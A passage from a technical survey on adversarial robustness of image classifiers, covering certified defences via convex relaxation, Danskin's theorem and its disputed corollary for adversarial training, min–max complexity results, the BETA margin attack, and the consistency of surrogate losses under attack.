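Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, kept some of the information that intervals discard. Let $z$ be the input to a ReLU and let $\ell$ and $u$ be its lowest and highest possible values. If $\ell$ is positive, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged, and if $u$ is negative, its output is always zero. The difficult case is $\ell<0<u$, where the graph of the ReLU has a kink. Wong and Kolter replaced the kinked line with the smallest triangle that contains it:

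$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le\frac{u\,(z-\ell)}{u-\ell}$$

The true output always satisfies these three inequalities. They also allow outputs that the neuron can't produce, so the lowest margin under them is never higher than the true one. But the bounds on $h$ now depend on $z$, and through $z$ on the pixels.

For both neurons in the example, $\ell=-0.2$ and $u=0.2$, so the upper edge of the triangle is $h\le0.5z+0.1$. Adding the two inequalities gives

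$$h_1+h_2\;\le\;0.5\big[(x_1+x_2-1)+(x_1-x_2)\big]+0.2\;=\;x_1-0.3\;\le\;0.3$$

The pixel $x_2$ cancels, which the interval calculation did not account for. The margin is therefore at least $0.35-0.3=0.05$, and the loss is at most 0.67. Since this bound is below 0.69, no allowed alteration changes the prediction.

| Method | Loss in the two-neuron network | Relation to the worst case |
|---|---|---|
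| FGSM | 0.53 | lower estimate |
| PGD, successful start | 0.62 | equal |
| Convex relaxation | 0.67 | upper bound |
| Intervals | 0.72 | upper bound |

In a full network, finding the lowest margin under these inequalities is a linear program, which would take too long to solve for every image at every training step. Wong and Kolter avoided this by using the program's dual, a companion problem in which any feasible solution, even one that isn't optimal, gives a valid bound on the lowest margin. They found that a calculation much like an ordinary backward pass produces a good feasible solution.

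The calculation also needs the bounds $\ell$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron, and tight bounds take a lot of computation to find. In the original method, this computation grew roughly with the square of the number of hidden neurons. Liang and colleagues say that researchers are still actively looking for tighter bounds that are practical to compute.

For small networks, mixed-integer programming can find the worst case exactly by representing each ReLU as either on or off. The number of combinations can double with every neuron that might switch, so the method is mainly useful for checking small networks after training.

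### What a guarantee costs

Proofs and attacks enclose a network's true robust accuracy from opposite sides:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

RobustBench includes one network trained for verification, a five-layer network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020). Its training combines interval bounds with a tighter linear relaxation. The table compares it with two adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

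| Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable training, 2020 | 44.7% | 32.6% | 32.2% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% | none listed |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | none listed |

The verifiable network's true robust accuracy lies between 32.2% and 32.6%, a difference of about 40 images in a test set of 10,000. But it misclassifies more than half of all unaltered images, and even the older adversarially trained network is more accurate under every attack that anyone has tried on it.

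The comparison overstates what is lost by requiring a guarantee, because the certified network is small and certified methods have improved since 2020. But the direction of the difference is well established. Wong and colleagues (2020) and Croce and Hein (2020) both observed that certified defences did not match the empirical robustness of adversarial training.

Certified training reduces accuracy on clean data partly because its bound is loose. It penalises a network for being hard to analyse as well as for being vulnerable. In the two-neuron example, training on the interval bound would have to reduce the weights on $h_1$ and $h_2$ by an eighth to certify an image that was already safe. Such reductions across many neurons and images push the network towards simpler functions, which fit the clean data less well.

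The choice also depends on how much harm a failure would do. An operator who needs the highest accuracy against known attacks would choose the adversarially trained network, although its 73.7% might fall if someone finds a better attack. No attack can lower the certified 32.2% on the same test images and perturbation set, but a classifier that is wrong on most clean images would be acceptable in few applications.

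## Whether gradient training lowers the worst-case loss

If the attack finds the worst alteration of every image, a small gradient step on an attacked image lowers the loss under that alteration. But the goal is to lower the worst-case loss, and a different alteration may be the worst one after the step.

### Danskin's theorem and a disputed corollary

Fix one image $x$ with label $y$, and write its worst-case loss as a function of the parameters:

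$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Let $\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)$ be the set of alterations that reach this maximum. There may be one or several. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives the rate at which $\phi$ changes when the parameters start to move in a direction $h$:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)}\;h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

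If several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the worst-case loss changes at the rate of whichever tied loss rises fastest (or falls slowest). The theorem requires a closed and bounded perturbation set, such as the usual box of pixel changes. It also requires the parameter gradient of the loss to exist everywhere and vary continuously with $\theta$ and $\delta$.

If only one alteration reaches the maximum, $\phi$ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that alteration. Later papers often give only this version. Maini and colleagues, for example, equate the two gradients without requiring a single worst alteration, although they warn that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the attack is inexact.

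Mądry and colleagues stated a stronger corollary, that a step against the gradient at any worst-case alteration lowers $\phi$ if that gradient isn't zero. To prove it, they took $h$ to be the gradient. One of the terms in the maximum is then $h\cdot h=\|h\|^2$, so $\phi'(\theta;h)$ is positive and the worst-case loss rises along $h$. They concluded that it falls along $-h$.

For a smooth function this last step would be correct. But $\phi$ can have a kink, and at a kink a function can rise in both directions. Applying the theorem to $-h$ gives

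$$\phi'(\theta;-h)=-\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)}\;h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

which is negative only if $h$ has a positive inner product with the gradient at every tied alteration. The proof checked this for one of them.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, published a counterexample to the corollary. They showed that the gradient at an optimal attack can raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. Cevher, one of the co-authors, teaches a one-line version:

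$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{-1\le\delta\le1}\theta\delta=|\theta|$$

At $\theta=0$ every $\delta$ gives a loss of 0, so the attack can return any of them. If it returns $\delta=1$, the gradient is 1 and a step of size $\eta$ moves the parameter to $-\eta$, which raises the worst-case loss from 0 to $\eta$.

This disproves the corollary, but it isn't very worrying by itself, because $\theta=0$ is already the minimum and no step could have helped. It would be worse if a good direction existed and the training step went the wrong way.

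### Two attacks that tie

That can happen with two parameters. Suppose two alterations tie for the worst, with parameter gradients $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-2,1)$. If the attack returns the first, the learner moves by $-\eta g_1=(-\eta,0)$. For small steps, each loss changes by the inner product of its gradient with the movement:

- Under the first alteration, the loss changes by $(1,0)\cdot(-\eta,0)=-\eta$.
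- Under the second, it changes by $(-2,1)\cdot(-\eta,0)=+2\eta$.

The worst-case loss therefore rises by $2\eta$. Stepping against $g_2$ instead raises the loss under the first alteration by $2\eta$. Averaging the two gradients doesn't work either, because the average is $(-0.5,0.5)$ and a step against it raises that loss by $0.5\eta$.

A better mixture does exist. Give $g_1$ a weight of $\lambda$ and $g_2$ a weight of $1-\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. These mixtures form the convex hull of the two gradients, here the line segment between them. Their squared length is

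$$(3\lambda-2)^2+(1-\lambda)^2$$

which is smallest at $\lambda=0.7$, where the mixture is $v=(0.1,0.3)$. Its inner product with $g_1$ is 0.1, and with $g_2$ it is $-0.2+0.3=0.1$. A step of $-\eta v$ therefore lowers both losses by $0.1\eta$.

The same construction works for any number of tied attacks. If $v$ is the shortest vector in the convex hull of their gradients, every gradient $g$ satisfies $g\cdot v\ge\|v\|^2$. A small enough step against $v$ therefore lowers all the tied losses, unless $v$ is zero, in which case no direction lowers all of them at a positive rate. This happens for $|\theta|$ at zero, where the convex hull is the interval from $-1$ to 1.

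It is also worth following the ordinary method for longer than one step. Suppose that the two gradients stay constant, and that at each step the learner attacks again and moves against the gradient of whichever loss is higher. Starting from a tie, with losses measured in units of $\eta$ relative to the start:

| Step | Gradient used | First loss | Second loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $g_1$ | −1 | 2 | 2 |
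| 2 | $g_2$ | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | $g_1$ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | $g_1$ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | $g_2$ | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| 6 | $g_1$ | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 7 | $g_1$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | $g_2$ | 1 | −5 | 1 |
| 9 | $g_1$ | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 10 | $g_1$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The worst-case loss rises at three of the ten steps and ends one unit lower than it started. The learner used $g_1$ seven times and $g_2$ three times, the same proportions as their weights in the shortest vector, $v$. Ten steps against $v$ would have reached the same parameters in a straight line.

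So the corollary can fail at a single step even when training makes progress over many steps. How far this applies to a network depends on how quickly its gradients change between steps. With a large learning rate, the gradients at step 10 may be largely unrelated to those at step 1.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues turned the shortest-vector idea into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction or DDi. An image can have infinitely many worst alterations, and a computer can't list them all. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains in an appendix on adapting the method to language models, DDi works with a finite set of attacks and looks for the best combination of their gradients. For a single image it amounts to this:

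1. Attack the image several times to collect a set of strong alterations.
2. Compute the parameter gradient of the loss at each one.
3. Find non-negative weights, adding up to one, that make the weighted sum of these gradients as short as possible.
4. Take a step against that sum.

The finite set is a substitute for the full set of worst alterations, so the step may still raise the loss on any worst alteration the finite set omits. Each update also takes more computation than in ordinary adversarial training, because the method needs several attacks and several parameter gradients instead of one of each.

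On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi training was more stable than PGD training and raised robust accuracy faster early on. This result holds for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation. Image classifiers normally include batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values by their mean and spread over the current batch of images. Most adversarially trained networks also use ReLU units, which are not smooth.

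PGD training still did better than DDi on networks with both ReLU and batch normalisation. Latorre and colleagues reported this as a limitation and wrote that current theory can't explain it. Batch normalisation breaks an assumption of the analysis, because it makes the loss on one image depend on how the attacker altered the other images in the batch. This explains why the theory doesn't apply to these networks, but not why PGD training does better on them despite using the supposedly worse direction.

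In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher lists momentum as a third element outside the theory. Momentum makes each update a running average of recent gradients. In the ten-step example, the average of the ten gradients is exactly the vector that DDi computes, so momentum may already provide some of DDi's benefit. This is a guess, and the example is far simpler than a network.

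Cevher says in his lecture course that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice. The talk leaves room for improvement through students tuning the method by hand, jokingly called "Graduate Student Descent". The counterexample is a correct objection to a proof, but there is little evidence so far that it identifies a serious fault in the usual training method.

### How often attacks tie

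The ordinary step can be defended because it uses the right gradient when one alteration is uniquely worst. Cevher agrees that it does, and ties for the worst alteration might seem too rare to matter.

A mathematical argument supports this view. Under Danskin's conditions $\phi$ is locally Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded near every point, so it has an ordinary gradient everywhere except on a set of zero volume. At points with an ordinary gradient, all tied alterations must have the same parameter gradient, because otherwise Danskin's formula would give $\phi$ a kink. Parameters drawn at random therefore almost never produce a harmful tie.

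Mądry and colleagues used a similar argument for the kinks of ReLU and max-pooling units, where the loss itself has no gradient. They expected training never to land exactly on such a point. Liang and colleagues instead give a version of Danskin's theorem for non-smooth losses. Their version replaces gradients with sets of generalised gradients and again gives a convex hull over all the optimal attacks. It needs a regularity condition that some simple functions don't meet, such as $-\operatorname{ReLU}(\theta)$ at zero.

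The zero-volume argument is incomplete because training takes steps of finite size. Suppose that in the two-attack example the first loss is higher than the second by a gap $c$, so there is no tie and the gradient $g_1$ is correct. A step of size $\eta$ still raises the second loss by $2\eta$. If $\eta$ is larger than $c/2$, the second loss ends up above the old maximum, so the worst-case loss rises. With a gap of 0.001 and a step of 0.01, it rises by 0.019, almost as much as the 0.02 rise from an exact tie.

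Training also tends to create ties for the highest loss. Repeatedly lowering the highest of several losses eventually brings it down to the level of the next highest, and after that either one can be the highest. For example, $|\theta|$ is the larger of $\theta$ and $-\theta$, and its minimum is at $\theta = 0$, where the two are equal, although a random $\theta$ would never land there.

Near-ties in the loss seem to be common. Mądry and colleagues' PGD restarts reached similar losses at widely separated perturbations, at angles close to 90 degrees to each other. In a similar measurement that Cevher shows in his talk, attacks from different starting points stayed a clear distance from each other and reached similar losses, all much higher than the clean loss. He concludes that optimised perturbations are typically not unique.

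However, near-ties are harmful only if the parameter gradients conflict. If the gradients for two tied alterations have a positive inner product, a small step against either gradient lowers both losses. Two alterations can look unrelated as pixel patterns and still have similar parameter gradients, for instance because both act through the same oversized weight. These measurements compare alterations and losses but not the angle between the parameter gradients, so they make frequent kinks plausible without showing how often a training step raises the worst-case loss.

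The training curves offer some indirect evidence. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily throughout training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it dropped sharply each time they reduced the step size. Large steps that kept overshooting kinks would explain these drops, but training without an attacker often shows them too, so they are only weak evidence of overshooting. A falling training loss can also mislead when the attack is weak, though much stronger attacks later confirmed most of the CIFAR-10 network's robustness.

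If PGD stops at a local peak, the corollary needs another adjustment. Mądry and colleagues suggested treating the peak as the true maximum over a smaller region around it. The training step then makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. Liang and colleagues give an example where even this fails, because the attack stops at a stationary point where the parameter gradient is zero and the training step leaves the parameters unchanged.

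### Alternating best responses

So far each player has moved a little at a time. The more familiar dynamic in game theory is best response, in which each player in turn adopts the best strategy against the other's current one. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* (Balcan and colleagues, 2022) analyses this form of adversarial training for a linear classifier and a simple statistical model of data with both robust and non-robust features. Alternating best responses may never converge in this game, even though it has a unique pure Nash equilibrium and the classifier at that equilibrium is provably robust.

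The earlier model with one strong feature and 30,000 weak ones shows how this can happen. Each weak feature has mean $0.01y$, and the attacker can change it by 0.02. Suppose the learner starts with the best linear classifier for clean data, which gives the weak features positive weights. The attacker's best reply is to shift their means to $-0.01y$. The learner's best reply to this altered data is to make those weights negative. The attacker then shifts the means to $0.03y$, and the learner makes the weights positive again.

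| Round | Mean of the weak features in the training data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.01y$ | 97.7% | 16% |
| 1 | $-0.01y$ | 16% | below 0.01% |
| 2 | $0.03y$ | 97.0% | 6% |
| 3 | $-0.01y$ | 16% | below 0.01% |

From round 1 on, play repeats every two rounds. Every classifier in the cycle is optimal for the data it was just trained on, but none is robust.

In equilibrium, the attacker shifts each weak feature by only 0.01, so that its mean is zero and it contains no information about the label. The learner then ignores the weak features and is right about 84% of the time, with or without an attack. But once the learner ignores these features, changing them does no damage, so a best-responding attacker could choose any change and has no particular reason to choose the 0.01 shift.

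In the same model, small gradient steps instead keep the weights on the weak features close to zero. When these weights are slightly positive, the attacker shifts the features' means to $-0.01y$, and the next step lowers the weights a little. When they are slightly negative, the means become $0.03y$, and the next step raises the weights by about three times as much. The weights keep crossing zero but stay within about one step of it, and a smaller learning rate brings them closer. The learner takes roughly three downward steps for each upward one, so the weak features have a mean of zero when averaged over those steps, the same as in the equilibrium.

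A best response fits the altered data completely, as if the attack would never change, while a gradient step makes a small correction before the attack is recomputed. The usual training loop is much closer to taking gradient steps. Attacking the data once, training to convergence on the result and only then attacking again would be close to using best responses, and the example gives a good reason not to train that way.

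Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved a positive result for adversarial training of a linear classifier on two classes that a straight boundary can separate, with a limit on the Euclidean length of each alteration. In this setting, gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin, meaning the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point. The error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

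Ties between worst-case alterations cause no trouble in that setting. Against a linear classifier with weights $w$, the worst alteration of length $\epsilon$ is $-\epsilon y\,w/\|w\|$, which is unique unless all the weights are zero. With per-pixel limits, ties occur whenever at least one weight is zero, and the robust classifier in the weak-feature model has 30,000 zero weights.

### The complexity of min–max optimisation

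Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to solve min–max problems in general, even locally, so training neural networks cannot rely on such a general guarantee. They consider a smooth function $f(u,v)$, where one player chooses $u$ to minimize $f$, the other chooses $v$ to maximize it, and every coordinate of $u$ and $v$ lies between 0 and 1. An algorithm can learn about $f$ only through queries, each of which returns its value or gradient at one point.

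The goal is modest. At an $\varepsilon$-approximate stationary point, neither player has an allowed direction that improves the outcome, to first order, by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$-\nabla_u f(u,v)\cdot(u'-u)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nabla_v f(u,v)\cdot(v'-v)\le\varepsilon$$

for all allowed $u'$ and $v'$. In the worst case, finding such a point takes a number of queries that is exponential in the dimension or in $1/\varepsilon$. The bound holds even for an algorithm with unlimited computing time between queries.

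The difficulty depends on the shape of the function:

| Problem | Solution sought | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Convex in $u$, concave in $v$ | near-optimal overall | polynomial in the dimension and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Minimisation of a non-convex function | approximate stationary point | about $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Non-convex in $u$, concave in $v$ | suitable local solution | polynomial in the dimension and $1/\varepsilon$ |
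| Non-convex in $u$, non-concave in $v$ | approximate stationary point | exponential |

Only the last row matches neural networks. Earlier results came close to covering this case. One exponential bound requires constraints that link the two players' choices, but adversarial training has none because the attacker's box doesn't depend on the parameters. A result by Bernasconi and Castiglioni covers independent constraints but relies on an unproved assumption about complexity classes.

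One difficulty is that simple gradient play can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. If both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size $\eta$ on $f(u,v)=uv$, each round multiplies their distance from the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so they spiral outwards until they hit a limit on their values. Adversarial training avoids this failure because the attacker searches again for a near-maximum before each of the learner's steps. On the same function, with $v$ between $-1$ and $1$, the learner's $u$ would move towards zero and then stay within one step of it.

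The 2026 theorem shows that for every algorithm some smooth function is hard. This rules out a proof of success that uses only smoothness, so any explanation of why adversarial training works has to use something specific to networks or data. The theorem doesn't show that adversarial training must fail, because the losses of image classifiers may be much easier than the hard functions. It also concerns finding stationary points, while the learner wants a low worst-case loss. At the best parameters, two separate alterations may tie for the highest loss but have gradients that push the parameters in opposite directions, in which case neither alteration forms a stationary point with those parameters. Conversely, the attacker at a stationary point may be at a local maximum far below the worst-case loss, so finding such a point reveals little about the worst case.

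Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, found conditions of this more specific kind. In their games each player has its own neural network, and the loss depends on the outputs of the two. Gradient play reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, with high probability, if all of the following hold:

- As a function of the outputs, the loss is strongly convex for the minimising player and strongly concave for the maximising player, and the term that couples them is linear in each player's output.
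- Both networks have two layers, with smooth activation functions and random Gaussian initial weights.
- The players take turns. In some of these games, simultaneous steps can diverge.
- The hidden layers are wide enough, with a width that grows as $n^3/d$ for $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each.

The number of steps then grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but the required width is extremely large. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $n^3/d$ is about 40 billion. This is only a rough indication of the width because the theorem leaves out constant factors, but layers in real networks have hundreds or thousands of units.

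Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis mention adversarial training among the applications that motivate their work, but standard adversarial training doesn't satisfy their conditions. The attacker changes the input to the learner's network and has no network of its own. That change passes through the layers the learner is training, so the loss isn't a simple coupling of two separate outputs.

They also prove that, for attacks on inputs in which both players adjust the inputs of networks with fixed random weights, alternating gradient steps reach an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than $1/\varepsilon$. This result doesn't cover adversarial training either, because there the weights change at every step and soon stop being random.

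## Whether attacker and defender should optimise the same loss

In the usual training loop, the learner lowers the same cross-entropy loss that the attacker raises. But people who use a classifier care about its errors, so the game they would like to play is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbf{1}\{\text{the model misclassifies }x+\delta\}\Big]$$

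where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The quantity that the learner minimises here is the robust error. Gradient methods can't play this game directly, because a tiny change to a pixel or a parameter almost never changes a prediction, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss for both players.

Robey, Latorre, Pappas, Hassani and Cevher (2023), in the paper behind Cevher's talk, object to having the attacker and defender optimise the same loss. A surrogate loss such as cross-entropy is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the error. A defender who makes it small therefore makes the error small too, but an attacker can make it large without causing any error.

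### A high loss without an error

Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two outputs:

| Output | True class | Best wrong class | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | correct | 2.21 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | wrong | 0.71 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks perturbation A, which leaves the prediction correct, even though perturbation B would have caused a misclassification. A better search wouldn't help, because A has the higher loss.

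Robey and colleagues also give a linear model in which this happens. It has two inputs and three classes, with scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input is $(0,-1)$, its true class is the first, and the attacker can move it by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.8. Within that distance, cross-entropy is highest at $(0,-0.2)$, where it equals 0.97, but the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the prediction is still correct. Moving diagonally to about $(0.57,-0.43)$ gives a loss of only 0.92, but the third class now scores 0.57 and the first 0.43, so the prediction is wrong. An attacker maximising cross-entropy gains from making both wrong classes fairly likely, while an error requires only one of them to score above the true class.

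The problem grows with the number of classes. With $K$ classes, a correct prediction gives the true class a probability of at least $1/K$, so its loss is at most $\ln K$. A wrong prediction gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least $\ln 2$. With ten classes, therefore, only losses between 0.69 and 2.30 can come from either a correct or a wrong prediction. With 1,000 classes, the upper end rises to 6.91. With two classes, the range shrinks to a single point, so an attacker who finds the highest loss also finds an error whenever one exists.

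### The margin attack

The remedy that Robey and colleagues propose is to give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class $j$, let

$$M_j(\delta)=f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y$$

be its lead over the true class, where $f_\theta(\cdot)_j$ is the model's score for class $j$ before the scores become probabilities. This is the margin with its sign reversed. The attacker maximises the lead over all wrong classes and all allowed alterations. If the maximum is positive, the attacker has found an error, and if it is negative, no allowed alteration causes one. The lead has a useful gradient, so the attacker can pursue errors without a surrogate that might mislead him.

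Their algorithm, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), works as follows:

1. For each wrong class, take several gradient steps that raise its lead, and project each step back into the perturbation set.
2. Compare the results and keep the alteration with the largest lead.
3. In training, take a descent step on the cross-entropy at that alteration.

The two players now optimise different functions, so the training game is no longer zero-sum. The game over errors that motivates it still is.

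When used to test nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, BETA gave accuracy estimates within 0.2 percentage points of those from the standard AutoAttack suite and ran about five times faster. But AutoAttack gave slightly lower accuracies every time, and one of AutoAttack's components, which also targets the wrong classes one by one, did at least as well as BETA with the same number of steps. The case against attacking with cross-entropy is strong, but evaluators had largely accepted it already.

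The evidence for BETA as a training method is more mixed. Robey and colleagues trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and tested them with five attacks. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the five attacks, both for the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and for the last checkpoint. TRADES and MART are two other variants of adversarial training.

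| Training | Clean, best | Under attack, best | Under attack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA is about as robust as the other methods and has higher clean accuracy. It is clearly more robust only at the last checkpoint.

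BETA also needs much more computation. With ten classes, it runs nine attacks per image, so ten steps require 90 gradient computations, compared with 10 for PGD. The 20-step version needs 180, so its small lead is weak evidence for the new objective. With 1,000 classes, BETA would run 999 attacks per image.

Another disadvantage is that Danskin's theorem no longer applies, because the attacker doesn't maximise the loss that the defender minimises. Changing the parameters can change the attacker's best perturbation, which in turn changes the cross-entropy. The usual gradient step ignores this effect.

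### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, adversarial training after a certain point keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images. It differs from catastrophic overfitting, which destroys robustness even on the training images.

Rice, Wong and Kolter described the effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network reached a robust error of 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, but the error had risen to 51.4% by the end of training. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). It also appeared on CIFAR-10 with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, where stopping early lowered the robust error from 31.1% to 28.4%.

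Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the surrogate loss and report that training against BETA eliminates it. In their results, accuracy under attack fell between the best and last checkpoints by 4.2 points for PGD, 3.7 for MART and 2.4 for TRADES, but by less than half a point for BETA with 5, 10 or 20 steps.

This is good evidence that BETA reduces robust overfitting on this network and data set, but it doesn't establish the cause. The objection to cross-entropy applies equally to training and test images, so it doesn't explain why robustness on the two diverges. BETA's alterations also tend to have a lower cross-entropy than those of a loss attack, so the network may simply memorise hard training images less. An experiment with two classes could help to identify the cause, because the two attacks then have the same maximisers. If PGD training still overfits, the mismatch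 between loss and error can't be the reason.

In practice, early stopping already recovers most of the robust accuracy lost to robust overfitting. It requires repeatedly attacking held-out images, but takes far less computation than BETA.

### What cross-entropy still guarantees

Robey and colleagues claim that using a surrogate "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". This is too strong. A wrong prediction has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, so if any allowed alteration causes an error, the worst-case loss at that input is at least $\ln 2$ too, even if a different, harmless alteration attains it. Averaging over the data gives

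$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\ln 2}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

For two classes, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* uses the same argument for any non-increasing loss $\phi$, with $\phi(0)$ in place of $\ln 2$.

In the linear example, the loss attacker misses the error but still finds a loss of 0.97. This is above 0.69, which indicates that the input may be vulnerable. The attacker's choice of A over B can misdirect training, but it doesn't invalidate the bound.

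A more serious weakness is that the bound is often too loose to be useful. An average worst-case loss of 0.07 guarantees a robust error of at most 10%, and a loss of 0.35 guarantees at most 50%. At 0.69 the bound reaches 100%, which holds for any classifier. The bound is therefore informative only if the true class's lowest probability under attack, averaged geometrically over inputs, is above one half.

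Many networks that classify photographs probably fail this test. Known attacks fool the 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues on 56% of test images. If the worst-case loss on those images averages 1.24 or more, equivalent to a typical probability of 0.29 on the true class, they alone raise the bound to 100% and make it vacuous. A loss-maximising attack could easily push the probability that low. For the best network on RobustBench in April 2026, known attacks succeed on 26% of images. An average worst-case loss of 1.8 on those images and 0.3 on the rest would also raise the bound to 100%.

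The strongest argument for the margin attack is that it gives a tighter bound. Let $\delta_M$ be the alteration with the largest lead. Whenever an error is possible, $\delta_M$ causes one, so the loss there is at least $\ln 2$. And since no alteration has a loss above the maximum,

$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[L(\theta,x+\delta_M,y)]}{\ln 2}\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)]}{\ln 2}$$

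Both bounds require an exact maximum, which neither PGD nor BETA can guarantee for a neural network.

The margin attacker gives a tighter bound on errors, but not an upper bound on expected loss under random noise. Suppose almost every alteration of an image leads to output A, with a loss of 2.21, and the few others lead to output B, with a loss of 0.71. The margin attacker picks B, but random noise nearly always produces A, so the expected noisy loss is close to 2.21. A learner who only wants to limit errors should prefer the margin attacker, while one who also needs reliable probabilities under noise has a reason to keep the attacker who maximises the loss.

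### Which surrogates are consistent under attack

The bound is not very informative when the best attainable robust error is well above zero. In that case, one can ask whether the surrogate is consistent, meaning that minimising it also minimises the robust error. Without an attacker, a convex loss of the form $\phi(yf(x))$ is consistent if $\phi$ slopes downwards at zero, as the logistic loss does.

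*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) proved that no convex loss of this form is consistent under attack for every data distribution. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* gives a short counterexample adapted from that paper. Two equally common classes are each spread evenly over the same ball, and the attacker can move any point in the ball to any other. The best possible robust error is one half, which a classifier achieves by always predicting the same class.

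Now take a classifier whose score is $0.01$ at the centre and $-0.01$ everywhere else. The attacker can move a point of either class to where the classifier mislabels it, so the robust error is 100%. Yet the worst-case logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{0.01})\approx0.698$, barely above its lowest possible value of 0.693. As the scores shrink towards zero, the loss approaches this optimum, but the robust error stays at 100%. The bound from the previous section still holds, but it is about 101%, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

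The exact condition for consistency under attack is

$$\inf_{\alpha}\tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big)<\phi(0)$$

Even when both labels are equally likely, a decisive score must have a lower average loss than a score of zero. Convex losses never satisfy this condition, because the average of a convex function at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is at least its value at zero. The $\rho$-margin loss satisfies it. This loss equals 1 for every score on the wrong side of zero and falls linearly from 1 at zero to 0 at a score of $\rho$ on the right side, so a score of $\rho$ has an average loss of one half. But the loss is flat wherever the model is wrong, so its gradient is zero on misclassified inputs and gradient descent can't use them. A sigmoid shifted to the right also satisfies the condition and has a slope everywhere, though a very small one far from its centre.

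Getting the definitions right took several attempts. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama showed in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) that, for linear models, no convex loss is calibrated under attack, where calibration means consistency checked at one input at a time. Awasthi and colleagues pointed out in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) that calibration doesn't imply consistency under attack, because the best prediction at one input then depends on the predictions around it. Meunier and colleagues criticised both papers for counting a score of exactly zero as an error for either label, a convention under which convex losses fail even without an attacker.

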